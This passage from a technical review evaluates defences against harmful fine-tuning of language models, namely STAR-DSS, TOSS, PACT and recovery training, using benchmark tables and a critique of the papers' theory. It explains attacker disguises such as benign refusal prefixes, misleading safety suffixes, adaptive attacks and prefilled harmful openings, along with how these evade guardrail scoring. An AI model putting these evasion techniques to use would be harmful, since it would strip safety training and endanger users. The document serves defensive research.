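A weight of 0.05 still allows some harmful learning. A simplified case shows how much. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the harmful one, which the customer's data always contains, has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model. Let $q$ be its probability under the tuned model. The learning term pushes up the token's raw score with strength $s(1-q)$. The penalty pulls it back with strength $\lambda(1-s)\,q(1-q)$ times the difference between the two models' log odds. The forces balance when

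$$q\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{0.001}{0.999}\right] = \frac{s}{\lambda(1-s)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this gives the following values.

| STAR score | Probability at which the harmful token settles |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 89% |
| 0.95 | Almost 100% |

In real training, many tokens push the same weights in different directions, and training may stop long before this balance is reached, so these estimates are rough. They suggest that the guardrail has to score harmful chunks well below 0.5, the usual threshold for labelling text "unsafe".

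The penalty is essential when the whole upload is harmful. Peng and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, so without the penalty, giving every token a learning weight of 0.05 would lead to nearly the same steps as ordinary training. In a mostly harmless file, the low weight on harmful chunks has more effect without the penalty, because the safe chunks dominate the gradient.

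### How added text changes the scores

A suffix can't raise the score of any chunk that ends before it, because that score depends only on the prompt and the first $kM$ tokens of the response. It can raise the score of only those harmful tokens that share a chunk with the start of the suffix. With five-token chunks, there are at most four such tokens.

The suffix's chunks may get high safety scores, as the assurance did with Granite Guardian. The fine-tuned model then learns to add the assurance after a harmful answer, which matters little if it rarely gives one. Some newer guardrails should avoid even this. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guardrail that scores every token. Its training data labels every token after the start of the harm as unsafe, so a closing assurance would count as unsafe too.

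With a benign prefix, the scores start high and fall when the response turns harmful. In the earlier example of a 20-token refusal followed by a harmful answer, the first four chunks contain only the refusal, and the model learns them at nearly full weight. The harmful answer begins at token 21, the first token of the fifth chunk. The guardrail scores that chunk after token 25, so the score for token 21 also reflects the four tokens after it.

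How quickly the guardrail reacts matters a great deal. In the simplified case, the token at the switch would settle at 3% if the score had fallen to 0.05 by the end of the chunk, and at 89% if it were still 0.8. Training like that in *HaloGuard 2.0* could help, since it gives tokens within 16 positions of such a switch three to five times the usual weight.

### Results on disguised data

Peng and colleagues tested STAR-DSS on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B as the guardrail. Each cell in the table gives the safety score on HEx-PHI and then on AdvBench. The untuned model scored 75.45 and 90.19.

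| Training data | Ordinary loss | Rejection sampling | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad | 4.85 / 3.27 | 56.36 / 79.23 | 72.12 / 89.42 |
| PureBad with a benign prefix | 4.55 / 3.65 | Not reported | 78.18 / 91.92 |
| PureBad with the assurance | 3.63 / 1.35 | 3.63 / 14.81 | 70.91 / 84.62 |
| GSM8K with 5% PureBad | 5.15 / 4.23 | 41.82 / 55.19 | 85.45 / 95.00 |

After training on data with the prefix, the model gave nine more safe responses than the untuned model on both HEx-PHI and AdvBench. After training on data with the assurance, it gave 15 fewer on HEx-PHI and 29 fewer on AdvBench. In both cases its MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the untuned model's. This is by far the best published result against these disguises.

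The prefix seems to have helped the defence slightly, since the scores are higher than for undisguised PureBad. This is probably because STAR-DSS gives the refusals nearly full weight in training, so the attacker's text further trains the model to refuse. But the difference is only 20 responses on HEx-PHI and 13 on AdvBench, and each figure comes from a single run.

With the assurance added, the model gave slightly fewer safe responses than with undisguised PureBad: four fewer on HEx-PHI and 25 fewer on AdvBench. Four other runs on the same data, with different settings, also fell below 89.42 on AdvBench, so the loss is probably real. Chunks that straddle the start of the suffix can't fully explain it, because one of those runs scored the response after every token. Learning the assurance may itself affect safety, but Peng and colleagues don't investigate this.

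### The headline gain and the choice of guardrail

The paper's headline figure is that STAR-DSS outperforms the best earlier defence by 20.41%. This refers to undisguised PureBad, where the best earlier defence was rejection sampling, and it is the mean of two relative gains:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{72.12 - 56.36}{56.36} + \frac{89.42 - 79.23}{79.23}\right) = \frac{27.96\% + 12.86\%}{2} = 20.41\%.$$

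The gains are 15.76 and 10.19 percentage points. On data with the assurance, they are 67 and 70 points, so the headline figures greatly understate the advantage against the attack this report covers.

Peng and colleagues also tried other guardrails on undisguised PureBad.

| Guardrail | False-negative rate | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 72.12 | 89.42 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | 72.12 | 85.58 |
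| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | 69.09 | 87.88 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 75.45 | 90.19 |

They write that safety correlates with the guardrail's false-negative rate, and that STAR-DSS loses only 3.84 points with a weaker guardrail, compared with 22.88 for rejection sampling. The table doesn't support this, because the two figures compare different pairs of guardrails. The 3.84-point drop is between the two Granite models, which have the same false-negative rate. The 22.88-point drop is between Granite Guardian-3.1-2B and Llama Guard-3-8B, and between those two STAR-DSS improved by 0.77 points. (Its scores with Llama Guard-3-8B match the untuned model's exactly on both tests, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.) STAR-DSS seems much less sensitive to the guardrail than rejection sampling, but these results don't show how its performance depends on the false-negative rate.

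Part of this robustness may come from keeping the examples that rejection sampling would drop, rather than from scoring partial responses. STAR-DSS uses those examples to keep the model close to the reference model. If PureBad has 100 examples, the 82 that Llama Guard-3-8B flagged were pulling the model back while it learned from the 18 that were missed. Peng and colleagues report no test that separates the two effects, such as running the same loss with one whole-response score for every token. This simpler version might do nearly as well on undisguised data, but it should do much worse on data with a suffix, because the misleading score would apply to the harmful tokens too.

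Adding trusted safe examples also narrows the gap between STAR-DSS and rejection sampling. When the provider added them to an undisguised PureBad upload, STAR-DSS scored 93.03 on HEx-PHI and 99.62 on AdvBench, while rejection sampling scored 91.52 and 99.23, a difference of five responses on HEx-PHI and two on AdvBench. For a provider with such examples, the main reason to use STAR-DSS is to defend against disguised uploads, but the paper does not test them with safe examples added.

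Results on larger models are encouraging but cover only undisguised harmful data. After training on PureBad, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored within a point of its original safety on both HEx-PHI and AdvBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety score rose from 61.82 to 80.00 on HEx-PHI and from 73.65 to 86.15 on AdvBench. It is unclear why training on entirely harmful data would make a model safer.

### Chunk length, penalty scale and cost

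Shorter chunks follow changes in a response more closely but require more guardrail calls. Peng and colleagues varied the chunk length on data containing the assurance, with $\lambda$ set to 1. They measured scoring time for 100 undisguised PureBad examples on eight A40 graphics processors.

| Chunk length in tokens | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | Scoring time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.64 | 86.92 | 1.92 |
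| 5 | 70.60 | 82.88 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 68.48 | 84.23 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 65.15 | 81.54 | 0.35 |

Five-token chunks are a sensible compromise for large files. Longer chunks save only a few seconds per 100 examples and tend to lower safety. For 10,000 examples of similar length, scoring would take about 43 minutes with five-token chunks and 3.2 hours with single tokens. But many uploads are small, and a provider could easily spend two minutes scoring 100 examples after every token. The larger Granite Guardian-3.1-8B took 1.38 minutes per 100 examples with five-token chunks. A guardrail that scores every token in one pass would avoid most of this scoring time.

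The penalty scale made little difference within a moderate range. On maths data with 5% PureBad, values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave AdvBench scores between 94.04 and 95.00. Peng and colleagues chose 0.5 because it did best and reported that same run as their result for this kind of data, which slightly favours their method. At a value of 2, the scores dropped to 71.21 on HEx-PHI and 82.12 on AdvBench. Both are below the untuned model's scores of 75.45 and 90.19, so a stronger pull towards the reference model could explain only part of the drop.

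### Tests by another team

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, compared their defence with STAR-DSS and several others. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples that mixed GSM8K with undisguised harmful data. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe responses to 1,000 harmful prompts, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

| Harmful share | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss | STAR-DSS |
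|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.1 / 67.2 | 13.5 / 69.0 | 13.5 / 59.8 |
| 5% | 21.0 / 64.7 | 15.7 / 69.7 | 17.8 / 60.6 |
| 10% | 27.6 / 64.7 | 17.6 / 67.6 | 16.8 / 57.1 |
| 20% | 28.0 / 65.1 | 22.3 / 69.2 | 17.9 / 63.7 |

With STAR-DSS, the share of unsafe responses rose by 4.4 percentage points between clean data and the most harmful mixture, compared with 12.9 points with the ordinary loss. The constrained loss, which uses a fixed schedule, was about as safe as STAR-DSS when the share of harmful training data was low, and was less safe only when it reached 20%. On HarmBench, after training with 10% harmful data, the constrained loss was slightly safer, with 21.25% unsafe responses compared with 24.50% for STAR-DSS.

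The loss of maths accuracy is puzzling. Peng and colleagues found that STAR-DSS raised GSM8K accuracy from 32.98% with ordinary training to 36.39%, and that Granite Guardian scored the maths answers close to 1 throughout. With such scores, STAR-DSS on clean maths data should be almost identical to ordinary training, but here its accuracy was 7.4 points lower. The two teams may have used different guardrails or implementations. Liu and colleagues saw no such loss on two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, so it may be specific to one model and its settings.

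Liu and colleagues found their method safer in each of these comparisons, with 8.9% unsafe responses when 10% of the training data was harmful. Teams usually tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare against, so the ranking deserves some caution. In their tests, STAR-DSS took 0.27 hours and 122 GB of graphics memory, compared with 0.19 hours and 97 GB for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues didn't test disguised data, so Peng and colleagues' results on it still lack an independent check.

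### The stated bound on harmfulness

Peng and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let $\text{Harm}(\pi)$ be the probability that model $\pi$ gives a harmful response to a randomly chosen prompt. Their theorem states that

$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \le \text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}} + \delta_{\text{chunk}}(M).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models over whole responses, averaged over prompts, and $\delta_{\text{chunk}}(M)$ is the guardrail's worst-case rate of missing a harmful chunk. They conclude that harm can increase only through a divergence that the penalty controls and the guardrail's errors.

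The inequality is true, but the guardrail term is redundant. One of the paper's own lemmas uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. It gives

$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \le \text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}}.$$

This already covers all harmful responses, including those that the guardrail would miss. Adding another non-negative term only weakens it. The result also holds for any two models, however the provider trained them, so it applies equally to the constrained loss. Peng and colleagues mistakenly list the guarantee as an advantage over fixed schedules.

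The guardrail term would be of little use even if the bound needed it. The term takes the worst case over all harmful chunks, and the STAR score is deterministic, so each chunk either passes the threshold or doesn't. A single missed chunk makes the term 1, and the bound then places no limit on harm. Granite Guardian missed 3% of PureBad's complete responses, so it very probably misses some chunks too.

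The KL term is informative only when the two models are extremely close. A divergence of 0.51 at a single token, as in the earlier two-token example, would allow harm to rise by 50 percentage points under the tighter formula and by more than 100 under the published one. Even under the tighter formula, the total divergence over the entire response must be at most 0.005 to guarantee a rise of no more than five points. Peng and colleagues don't report the divergence of any model they trained.

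They argue that training keeps this divergence small, using a lemma that bounds it by the loss:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{KL}} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\lambda \, \min_k (1 - s_k)}.$$

In the worked example, the smallest value of $1 - s_k$ is 0.05, so the bound is 40 times the loss. If one chunk scores 0.999, the bound rises to 2,000 times the loss. If a chunk scores exactly 1, which can happen through rounding, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Such a chunk has no penalty, so nothing in the loss limits how far the model can move there. Ordinary maths answers and convincing refusals both score close to 1, so the lemma is weakest on honest data and on benign prefixes.

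A more basic problem with the lemma is that $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ averages over responses the tuned model writes itself, while the training loss measures divergence only along the customer's responses. Low divergence on the uploaded text doesn't guarantee low divergence elsewhere. Suppose both models begin a response with opening A 1% of the time and with opening B 99% of the time, and every uploaded response begins with A. The models agree completely after A, but after B the reference model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the tuned model 99% of the time. The divergence is then zero along the uploaded text but about 4.5 over the tuned model's own responses, and the rate of harmful answers has risen by 97 percentage points.

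Real training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, because a model uses the same weights in every context, and staying close in some tends to keep it close in others. But this is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle, so for now the case for STAR-DSS rests on its test results. A provider could make the method match the theorem more closely by sampling responses from the tuned model during training and applying the penalty to those, but this would take considerably more computation.

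### Disguises designed for partial scoring

Peng and colleagues wrote their prefix and suffixes to defeat other defences. They report no test against a customer who knows that the provider scores partial responses and designs the added text around this. Such a customer would need to keep the score high throughout the harmful passage, which is harder than changing a final verdict but may be possible. Zloczower et al. (2026) surveyed 15 recent fine-tuning defences and developed an adaptive attack that breaks defences previously tested only against fixed attacks. Good results against two fixed disguises are therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker.

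The scores may be unreliable because models such as Llama Guard are built to classify complete text, as Kavumba and colleagues point out. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that a detector trained on complete responses did clearly worse on partial ones. Earlier text can also affect how a guardrail rates what follows, as opening refusals did in tests by Feng and colleagues.

Providers should therefore choose a guardrail for STAR-DSS by its performance on partial text. *SentGuard* (2026) uses suitable measures, including the share of unsafe responses that a guardrail detects within the first few sentences and how often it flags a safe response at any point. False flags matter for honest customers because a low safety score on a harmless passage weakens the training they paid for.

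Because a provider has the complete response before training begins, it could also give each chunk the lower of its own score and the next chunk's score. A guardrail that reacted one chunk late would then do less damage at the end of a prefix, and a suffix still couldn't raise any earlier score. This would need no extra guardrail calls, though it would reduce learning from some safe text just before a passage that the guardrail flags. Peng and colleagues do not test this variant.

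### A reference model that complies

The KL penalty can only make the model as safe as the reference model's predictions, and the reference model may assign a higher probability to harmful text once the customer's text has turned harmful. If the reference model gives the next harmful token a probability of 0.5, a fine-tuned model that matches it exactly will do the same.

When Peng and colleagues gave untuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the AdvBench prompts with a response opening that agreed to the request, only 13.27% of its responses were safe, compared with 90.19% without the opening. The penalty can therefore make a tuned model unlikely to start a harmful answer, but it does little to make the model stop once it has started. The method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* corrects the reference model's predictions for this weakness.

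A model trained with STAR-DSS did better in this test, with 44.42% safe responses. But its training data combined maths, harmful examples and trusted safe examples in a ratio of 9:1:1. Peng and colleagues don't report how other methods perform when trained on that mixture, so the improvement may have come largely from the safe examples. A reference model that could return to refusing partway through a harmful answer would give the penalty a better target.

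## Scoring tokens with comparison models

STAR-DSS uses a guardrail model to score partial responses. Two methods from March 2026 instead compare the probabilities that two language models assign to the same token. TOSS, from Li and colleagues, uses the comparison to decide which tokens of the customer's data to leave out of training. PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, uses it to find the tokens that matter most for refusing, then keeps the tuned model's confidence in those tokens close to the reference model's.

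### The TOSS score

The provider makes two copies of the reference model. It trains one on harmful requests with harmful answers, which gives a safety-degraded model $\pi_h$. It trains the other on useful examples similar to the customer's task, which gives a task model $\pi_u$. The score of a token in the customer's data is

$$S(y_t) = \log \pi_h(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

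which is the token's loss under the task model minus its loss under the safety-degraded model. Adding and subtracting the log probability under the reference model splits the score in two:

$$S(y_t) = \big[\log \pi_h - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] + \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_u\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much harmful training raised the token's probability, and the second measures how much useful training lowered it. The table gives invented examples.

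| Token | Probability under $\pi_h$ | Probability under $\pi_u$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a harmful answer | 0.6 | 0.01 | 4.09 |
| Token in the middle of a harmful answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Token in a maths answer | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.69 |
| First token of a refusal | 0.05 | 0.9 | −2.89 |

The provider ranks all the tokens in the uploaded file together and masks the top 10%. A masked token adds nothing to the loss, but it stays in the text as context for later tokens. Ranking across the whole file matters because harmful examples contain far more high-scoring tokens than harmless ones. When Li and colleagues masked the same share of every response instead, the tuned model was much less safe. Dropping whole examples by their average score also did worse. Using the safety-degraded model alone improved safety, but it masked many tokens needed for the task.

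### Unsafe tokens after the opening

The case for scoring every token comes from measuring where tuning weakens safety. At each position in the customer's data, Li and colleagues took the tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model and subtracted its KL divergence from the safety-degraded model. A high value means that the tuned model has moved from safe towards unsafe behaviour. The highest values came in the first few tokens, as shallow safety alignment would predict, but some later tokens also had high values, including harmless-looking words as well as words for crimes.

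The researchers then tried simply masking the first five tokens of every response. The tuned model was safer than one trained on all the tokens but did worse on ordinary instructions. The first five tokens of a response to a multiple-choice question, for instance, may contain the whole answer. This mask would presumably fail against a benign prefix for the same reason as the constrained loss.

### Results with TOSS

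The main tests used the same training data as the TruthfulQA test described earlier, about a fifth of which was harmful. GPT-4o compared each response with one from a model tuned on the same data without a defence, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table also gives attack success rates. SEAL is an earlier method that drops whole examples, and TOSS-Pro is an iterative version of TOSS.

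| Model | Method | Safety win rate on HEx-PHI | Attack success rate on HEx-PHI | Task win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No defence | 50 | 86.96 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SEAL | 68.83 | 73.93 | 57.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TOSS | 87.54 | 54.54 | 68.37 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TOSS-Pro | 93.79 | 43.63 | 68.85 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | No defence | 50 | 87.57 | 50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SEAL | 50.33 | 82.42 | 52.51 |
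| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TOSS | 69.90 | 58.78 | 57.29 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TOSS-Pro | 74.43 | 59.09 | 60.73 |

The win rates overstate the defence's strength because a response can win a comparison with a very harmful one and still be harmful. Even with TOSS-Pro, the attack success rate on Llama-3 was 43.63%.

That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Some of their sample responses decline in a friendly tone that such a search could miss. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model instead and found that TOSS lowered the attack success rate on the same training data from 52.8% to 21.9%, but raised false refusals of harmless requests from 4.7% to 10.4%. The phrase search had shown a slight fall in false refusals. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their way of counting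 seems better. A phrase search would be especially misleading for response adaptation, where the tuned model refuses and then answers.

TOSS-Pro improves the safety-degraded model in rounds. In each round, the provider scores the customer's data, adds the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful training set and trains the safety-degraded model further. One round raised the safety win rate on Llama-3 from 87.54% to 91.13%, and a second raised it to 93.79%. Adding randomly chosen examples instead gave no improvement.

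The rounds matter most when the provider starts with little harmful data. On Llama-2, plain TOSS had a safety win rate of about 69% when the safety-degraded model had trained on 1,300 harmful examples, but only 43.81% with 500, which is worse than no defence. After two rounds, both versions reached about 74%. The harmful data doesn't have to cover every subject. When Li and colleagues left out privacy violations and added privacy-violation examples to the customer's data, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 53.03%, about the same as in the main test.

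### How PACT finds safety tokens

PACT compares a safety-trained model with its base model. The safety-trained model answers a set of harmful questions, usually with refusals. At each position in these answers, the provider subtracts each vocabulary token's probability under the base model from its probability under the safety-trained model. The average difference over all positions and questions is the token's safety weight $w_v$. PACT keeps the 50 largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

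For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the top ten tokens include "I", "cannot" and "request", but also "and" and "is", which may reflect the style of refusals more than the decision to refuse. *EOPSA* (2026) reports a related problem in safety training that uses only 2% of token positions. Choosing the positions where two models' predictions differed most gave an average safety score 4.75 points lower than choosing them by comparing the two models' most likely tokens. Like PACT, *SafeSteer* (2026) limits a KL penalty to a small set of tokens found by comparing two models.

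The paper tested the 50 tokens by changing their raw scores in Qwen2.5-7B while it answered harmful prompts. Raising the scores cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of random tokens had almost no effect. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Making these tokens more likely is therefore enough to prevent most harmful answers, but the model can often avoid harm without them. This result doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that safety depends strongly on them.

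### The weighted KL term

At each position, PACT forms a target distribution over the safety tokens,

$$q_t(v) = \frac{w_v \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{u} w_u \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

and compares it with the tuned model's distribution over the same tokens, $r_t(v)$, which has no weights. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{r_t(v)},$$

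with $\lambda = 3$ in the main tests. Suppose there are two safety tokens with weights 0.04 and 0.01, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.45. The target is then 0.8 and 0.2. A model that still matches the reference model has 0.5 and 0.5 within the set, so its divergence is already 0.19. The term therefore pushes the tuned model to favour the most heavily weighted tokens even more than the reference model does.

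The paper leaves unclear whether the tuned model's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. If they are, the penalty compares only the proportions among safety tokens. A tuned model could then cut each safety token to a thousandth of its former probability and give the rest to a harmful token without changing the penalty. If they aren't, the penalty pushes the model towards safety tokens everywhere, even in the middle of a maths answer. That is hard to reconcile with the small penalty the paper reports on task data, so rescaling seems more likely.

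In that case, the term protects the total probability of refusal tokens only indirectly, through weights the model uses for many predictions. It does seem to have this effect, since the raw scores of the safety tokens collapsed at the first four positions under ordinary training but declined much less with PACT.

### Correcting the reference signal

The reference model is a poor guide after harmful text, and PACT addresses this with a second reading from it. The first reading uses the prompt and the response so far. The second omits the prompt and uses only the response so far, which the paper argues makes it less susceptible to harmful preceding text. PACT mixes the raw scores from the two:

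$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1 - c_t)\, z_{\text{full}} + c_t\, z_{\text{no prompt}}, \qquad c_t = \sigma\big(I_{\text{tuned}} - I_{\text{no prompt}}\big).$$

Here $I$ is the share of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability within the set, so it measures how widely a model spreads its probability among them. If the tuned model needs 20 of the 50 tokens and the second reading needs 5, then $c_t = \sigma(0.4 - 0.1) \approx 0.57$. Both values of $I$ lie between 0 and 1, so $c_t$ lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. The target before any fading is therefore always a substantial mixture of the two readings, and the amount of apparent contamination changes it only moderately.

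The second reading made the largest difference in tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 10% harmful data mixed into the news-sorting task. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Version | Attack success rate on HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Penalty on safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Safety weights added | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Reading without the prompt added | 10.5% | 88.7% |
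| Correction fades at later positions | 13.5% | 89.1% |

The final version fades out the second reading after a set number of tokens. This lowered the attack success rate slightly on one set of harmful prompts and raised it on two others, so a provider could reasonably leave out the fade-out.

### Results with PACT

The next table shows HarmBench attack success rates and maths accuracy after training on GSM8K with 10% harmful data.

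| Model | Attack success before tuning | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, PACT | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.65% | 80.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 75.59% | 75.82% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% | 46.40% | 44.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.0% | 86.0% | 14.5% | 75.74% | 79.76% |

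PACT prevented most of the damage on all four models, and accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points. The ranges of attack success rates the paper emphasises come only from Qwen. On that model, the HarmBench rate was 11% when 30% of the news data was harmful. The paper reports no test on an entirely harmful upload.

### What a benign prefix would do

Li and colleagues do not test response adaptation, but *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* includes a test that comes close, though its description is ambiguous. The researchers put a fixed refusal in front of adversarial prompts and mixed these examples into training data that was already 10% harmful. The HarmBench attack success rate was 95% with ordinary training and 5.5% with PACT. Without the added refusal, the rate with PACT was 1.5%.

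It is unclear whether the refusal came before the user's request or before the model's response, and only the second would be response adaptation. Most or all of the original harmful examples also seem to have stayed undisguised. An opening refusal can mislead the judge, Llama Guard-3-8B. The result is encouraging, but what follows is mostly inferred from how the methods work.

TOSS would give the opening refusal a low score, so the model would learn it at full weight, which does no harm in itself. The more important score is the one where the response turns harmful. The task model should still give harmful text a very low probability there, perhaps 0.001. The safety-degraded model has learned to answer harmful requests directly, and its training data may not have included refusals followed by answers. If the safety-degraded model gives the harmful token a probability of 0.05, the score is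 3.9 and TOSS probably masks the token. If the probability is 0.002, the score is only 0.7 and the token may stay in training.

Leong and colleagues found that harmful tuning makes a model much worse at completing a refusal, which suggests that the score would often be high. Later harmful tokens are a bigger problem, because both models may assign them high probability once the answer has started. TOSS could then mask the switch but train on much of the answer after it. Masking a token also stops the customer's data only from raising its probability directly. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't hold that probability down as the model learns from nearby text.

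TOSS-Pro should do better. If its first round picks out some disguised examples, the safety-degraded model trains on them and learns that harmful text can follow a refusal. The switch from refusal to harmful text would then score higher in the next round. This is worth testing because the method would be learning the disguise from the attacker's own file.

The attack keeps the words of the refusal, so PACT's penalty can help only if it also protects what should come next. After a refusal, a safe model usually ends its response or offers other help. The top ten safety tokens for Llama-3.1-8B include the marker that ends a response, so PACT may protect stopping as well as refusing on that model. The marker isn't in the published top tens for the other three models, though it could be among their 50 safety tokens. If the penalty compares only proportions within the set, it also doesn't directly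 stop a harmful token from taking probability away from all the tokens in it.

The second reading probably adds little at the switch, where both readings follow a refusal and should favour a safe continuation, but it should matter more a few tokens later. A long prefix could delay the harmful text until the correction has begun to fade, though the paper found stable results when the fading started anywhere from 8 to 128 tokens into the response. A provider worried about prefixes should choose a later start or no fading.

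*GradShield* (2026) tested a whole-example filter that uses a signal based on a token that typically begins refusals. When every harmful response started with that token, the filter still reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 7%. However, the added openings were agreements to help, so the test doesn't show how the filter would handle a refusal.

### What a misleading suffix would do

Both methods should resist a misleading suffix better than rejection sampling does, although neither paper tests one. As with STAR scores, a suffix can't change the TOSS score or the PACT penalty of any token before it.

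A suffix could still affect which tokens TOSS masks, since TOSS always masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in the file. A low-scoring suffix would slightly help the defence, because a longer file means more masked tokens. But the suffix might score high, as *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found with a different scoring method that harmful text kept the scores of later harmless tokens high. If the same happened with TOSS, it would mask suffix tokens instead of some tokens in the harmful answer. Masking every token above a fixed score would avoid this.

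The fixed share is a more basic problem when the whole upload is harmful, because 90% of the tokens stay in training with or without a suffix. Li and colleagues tested uploads that were up to 70% harmful. At 70%, the safety win rate on HEx-PHI was still about 69%, but they give no attack success rates for those tests.

### Data, models and computing time

| Requirement | TOSS | PACT |
|---|---|---|
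| Trusted data | Harmful questions with harmful answers, and useful examples similar to the customer's task | Harmful questions only |
| Extra models | A safety-degraded model and a task model | The base model once, and the reference model throughout training |
| Cost compared with ordinary fine-tuning | 1.72 times the GPU-hours | 1.60 times the training time and 1.82 times the memory |

The measurements come from different experiments, so the small difference in time means little. Chen and colleagues measured the figure for TOSS. Training the two models and scoring the data took most of the extra time. Wu and colleagues found that this preparation took 675 minutes and 242 GB of memory for a 27-billion-parameter model and about 14,000 examples.

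A provider can reuse the two TOSS models for other customers with similar tasks. It can also reuse the masked data on models that split text into the same tokens, as Li and colleagues did with two smaller Llama models. Reusing the masks on other models works poorly. After training on harmless data with transferred masks, Gemma-3-12B had an attack success rate of 33.6% on HEx-PHI, compared with 24.2% without a defence. Wu and colleagues got much better results from TOSS when the model they were tuning did the scoring.

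For an unusual task, the task model may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the provider might have no suitable data except the customer's own upload, which it can't trust. PACT avoids this problem and needs no harmful answers, but it does need the base model, which a company that tunes another developer's model may not have.

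## Training models to resume refusing partway through a response

A KL penalty should work better if the reference model resumes refusing after harmful text has begun. A provider can train a model to do this before receiving any customer data. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for such protections, calls this an alignment-stage defence, the only kind that also stays relevant when a developer releases a model's weights.

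### Recovery examples

In their paper on shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues built training examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns to a refusal. Each combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to write the refusal next. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha) \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

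with $\alpha = 0.2$. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, so that the model keeps its usual behaviour. The harmful tokens serve only as context and have no loss term, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on 256 such combinations. Because they had no access to Meta's safety training, they could only add recovery examples to a finished model. They expect this to work less well than including the examples from the start.

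Even so, the training affected the model's output much further into the response. Over the later tokens of harmful answers, the KL divergence from the base model became far higher than before. In a test of general instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

### Harmful openings supplied at generation time

Qi and colleagues then gave both models the beginning of a harmful answer to continue. The table shows attack success rates.

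| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The protection weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. When Zhang and colleagues began a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B's responses with 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of prompts. It still refused far more often than the original Gemma model, whose refusal rate was at most 1.3%.

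### Later fine-tuning

The tests above don't change the model's weights, so they can't show whether the new behaviour survives fine-tuning by a customer. To test this, Qi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on the recovery-trained model. The table gives attack success rates on direct harmful requests, with and without the constrained loss.

| Customer's data | Original, ordinary loss | Recovery-trained, ordinary loss | Original, constrained loss | Recovery-trained, constrained loss |
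|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
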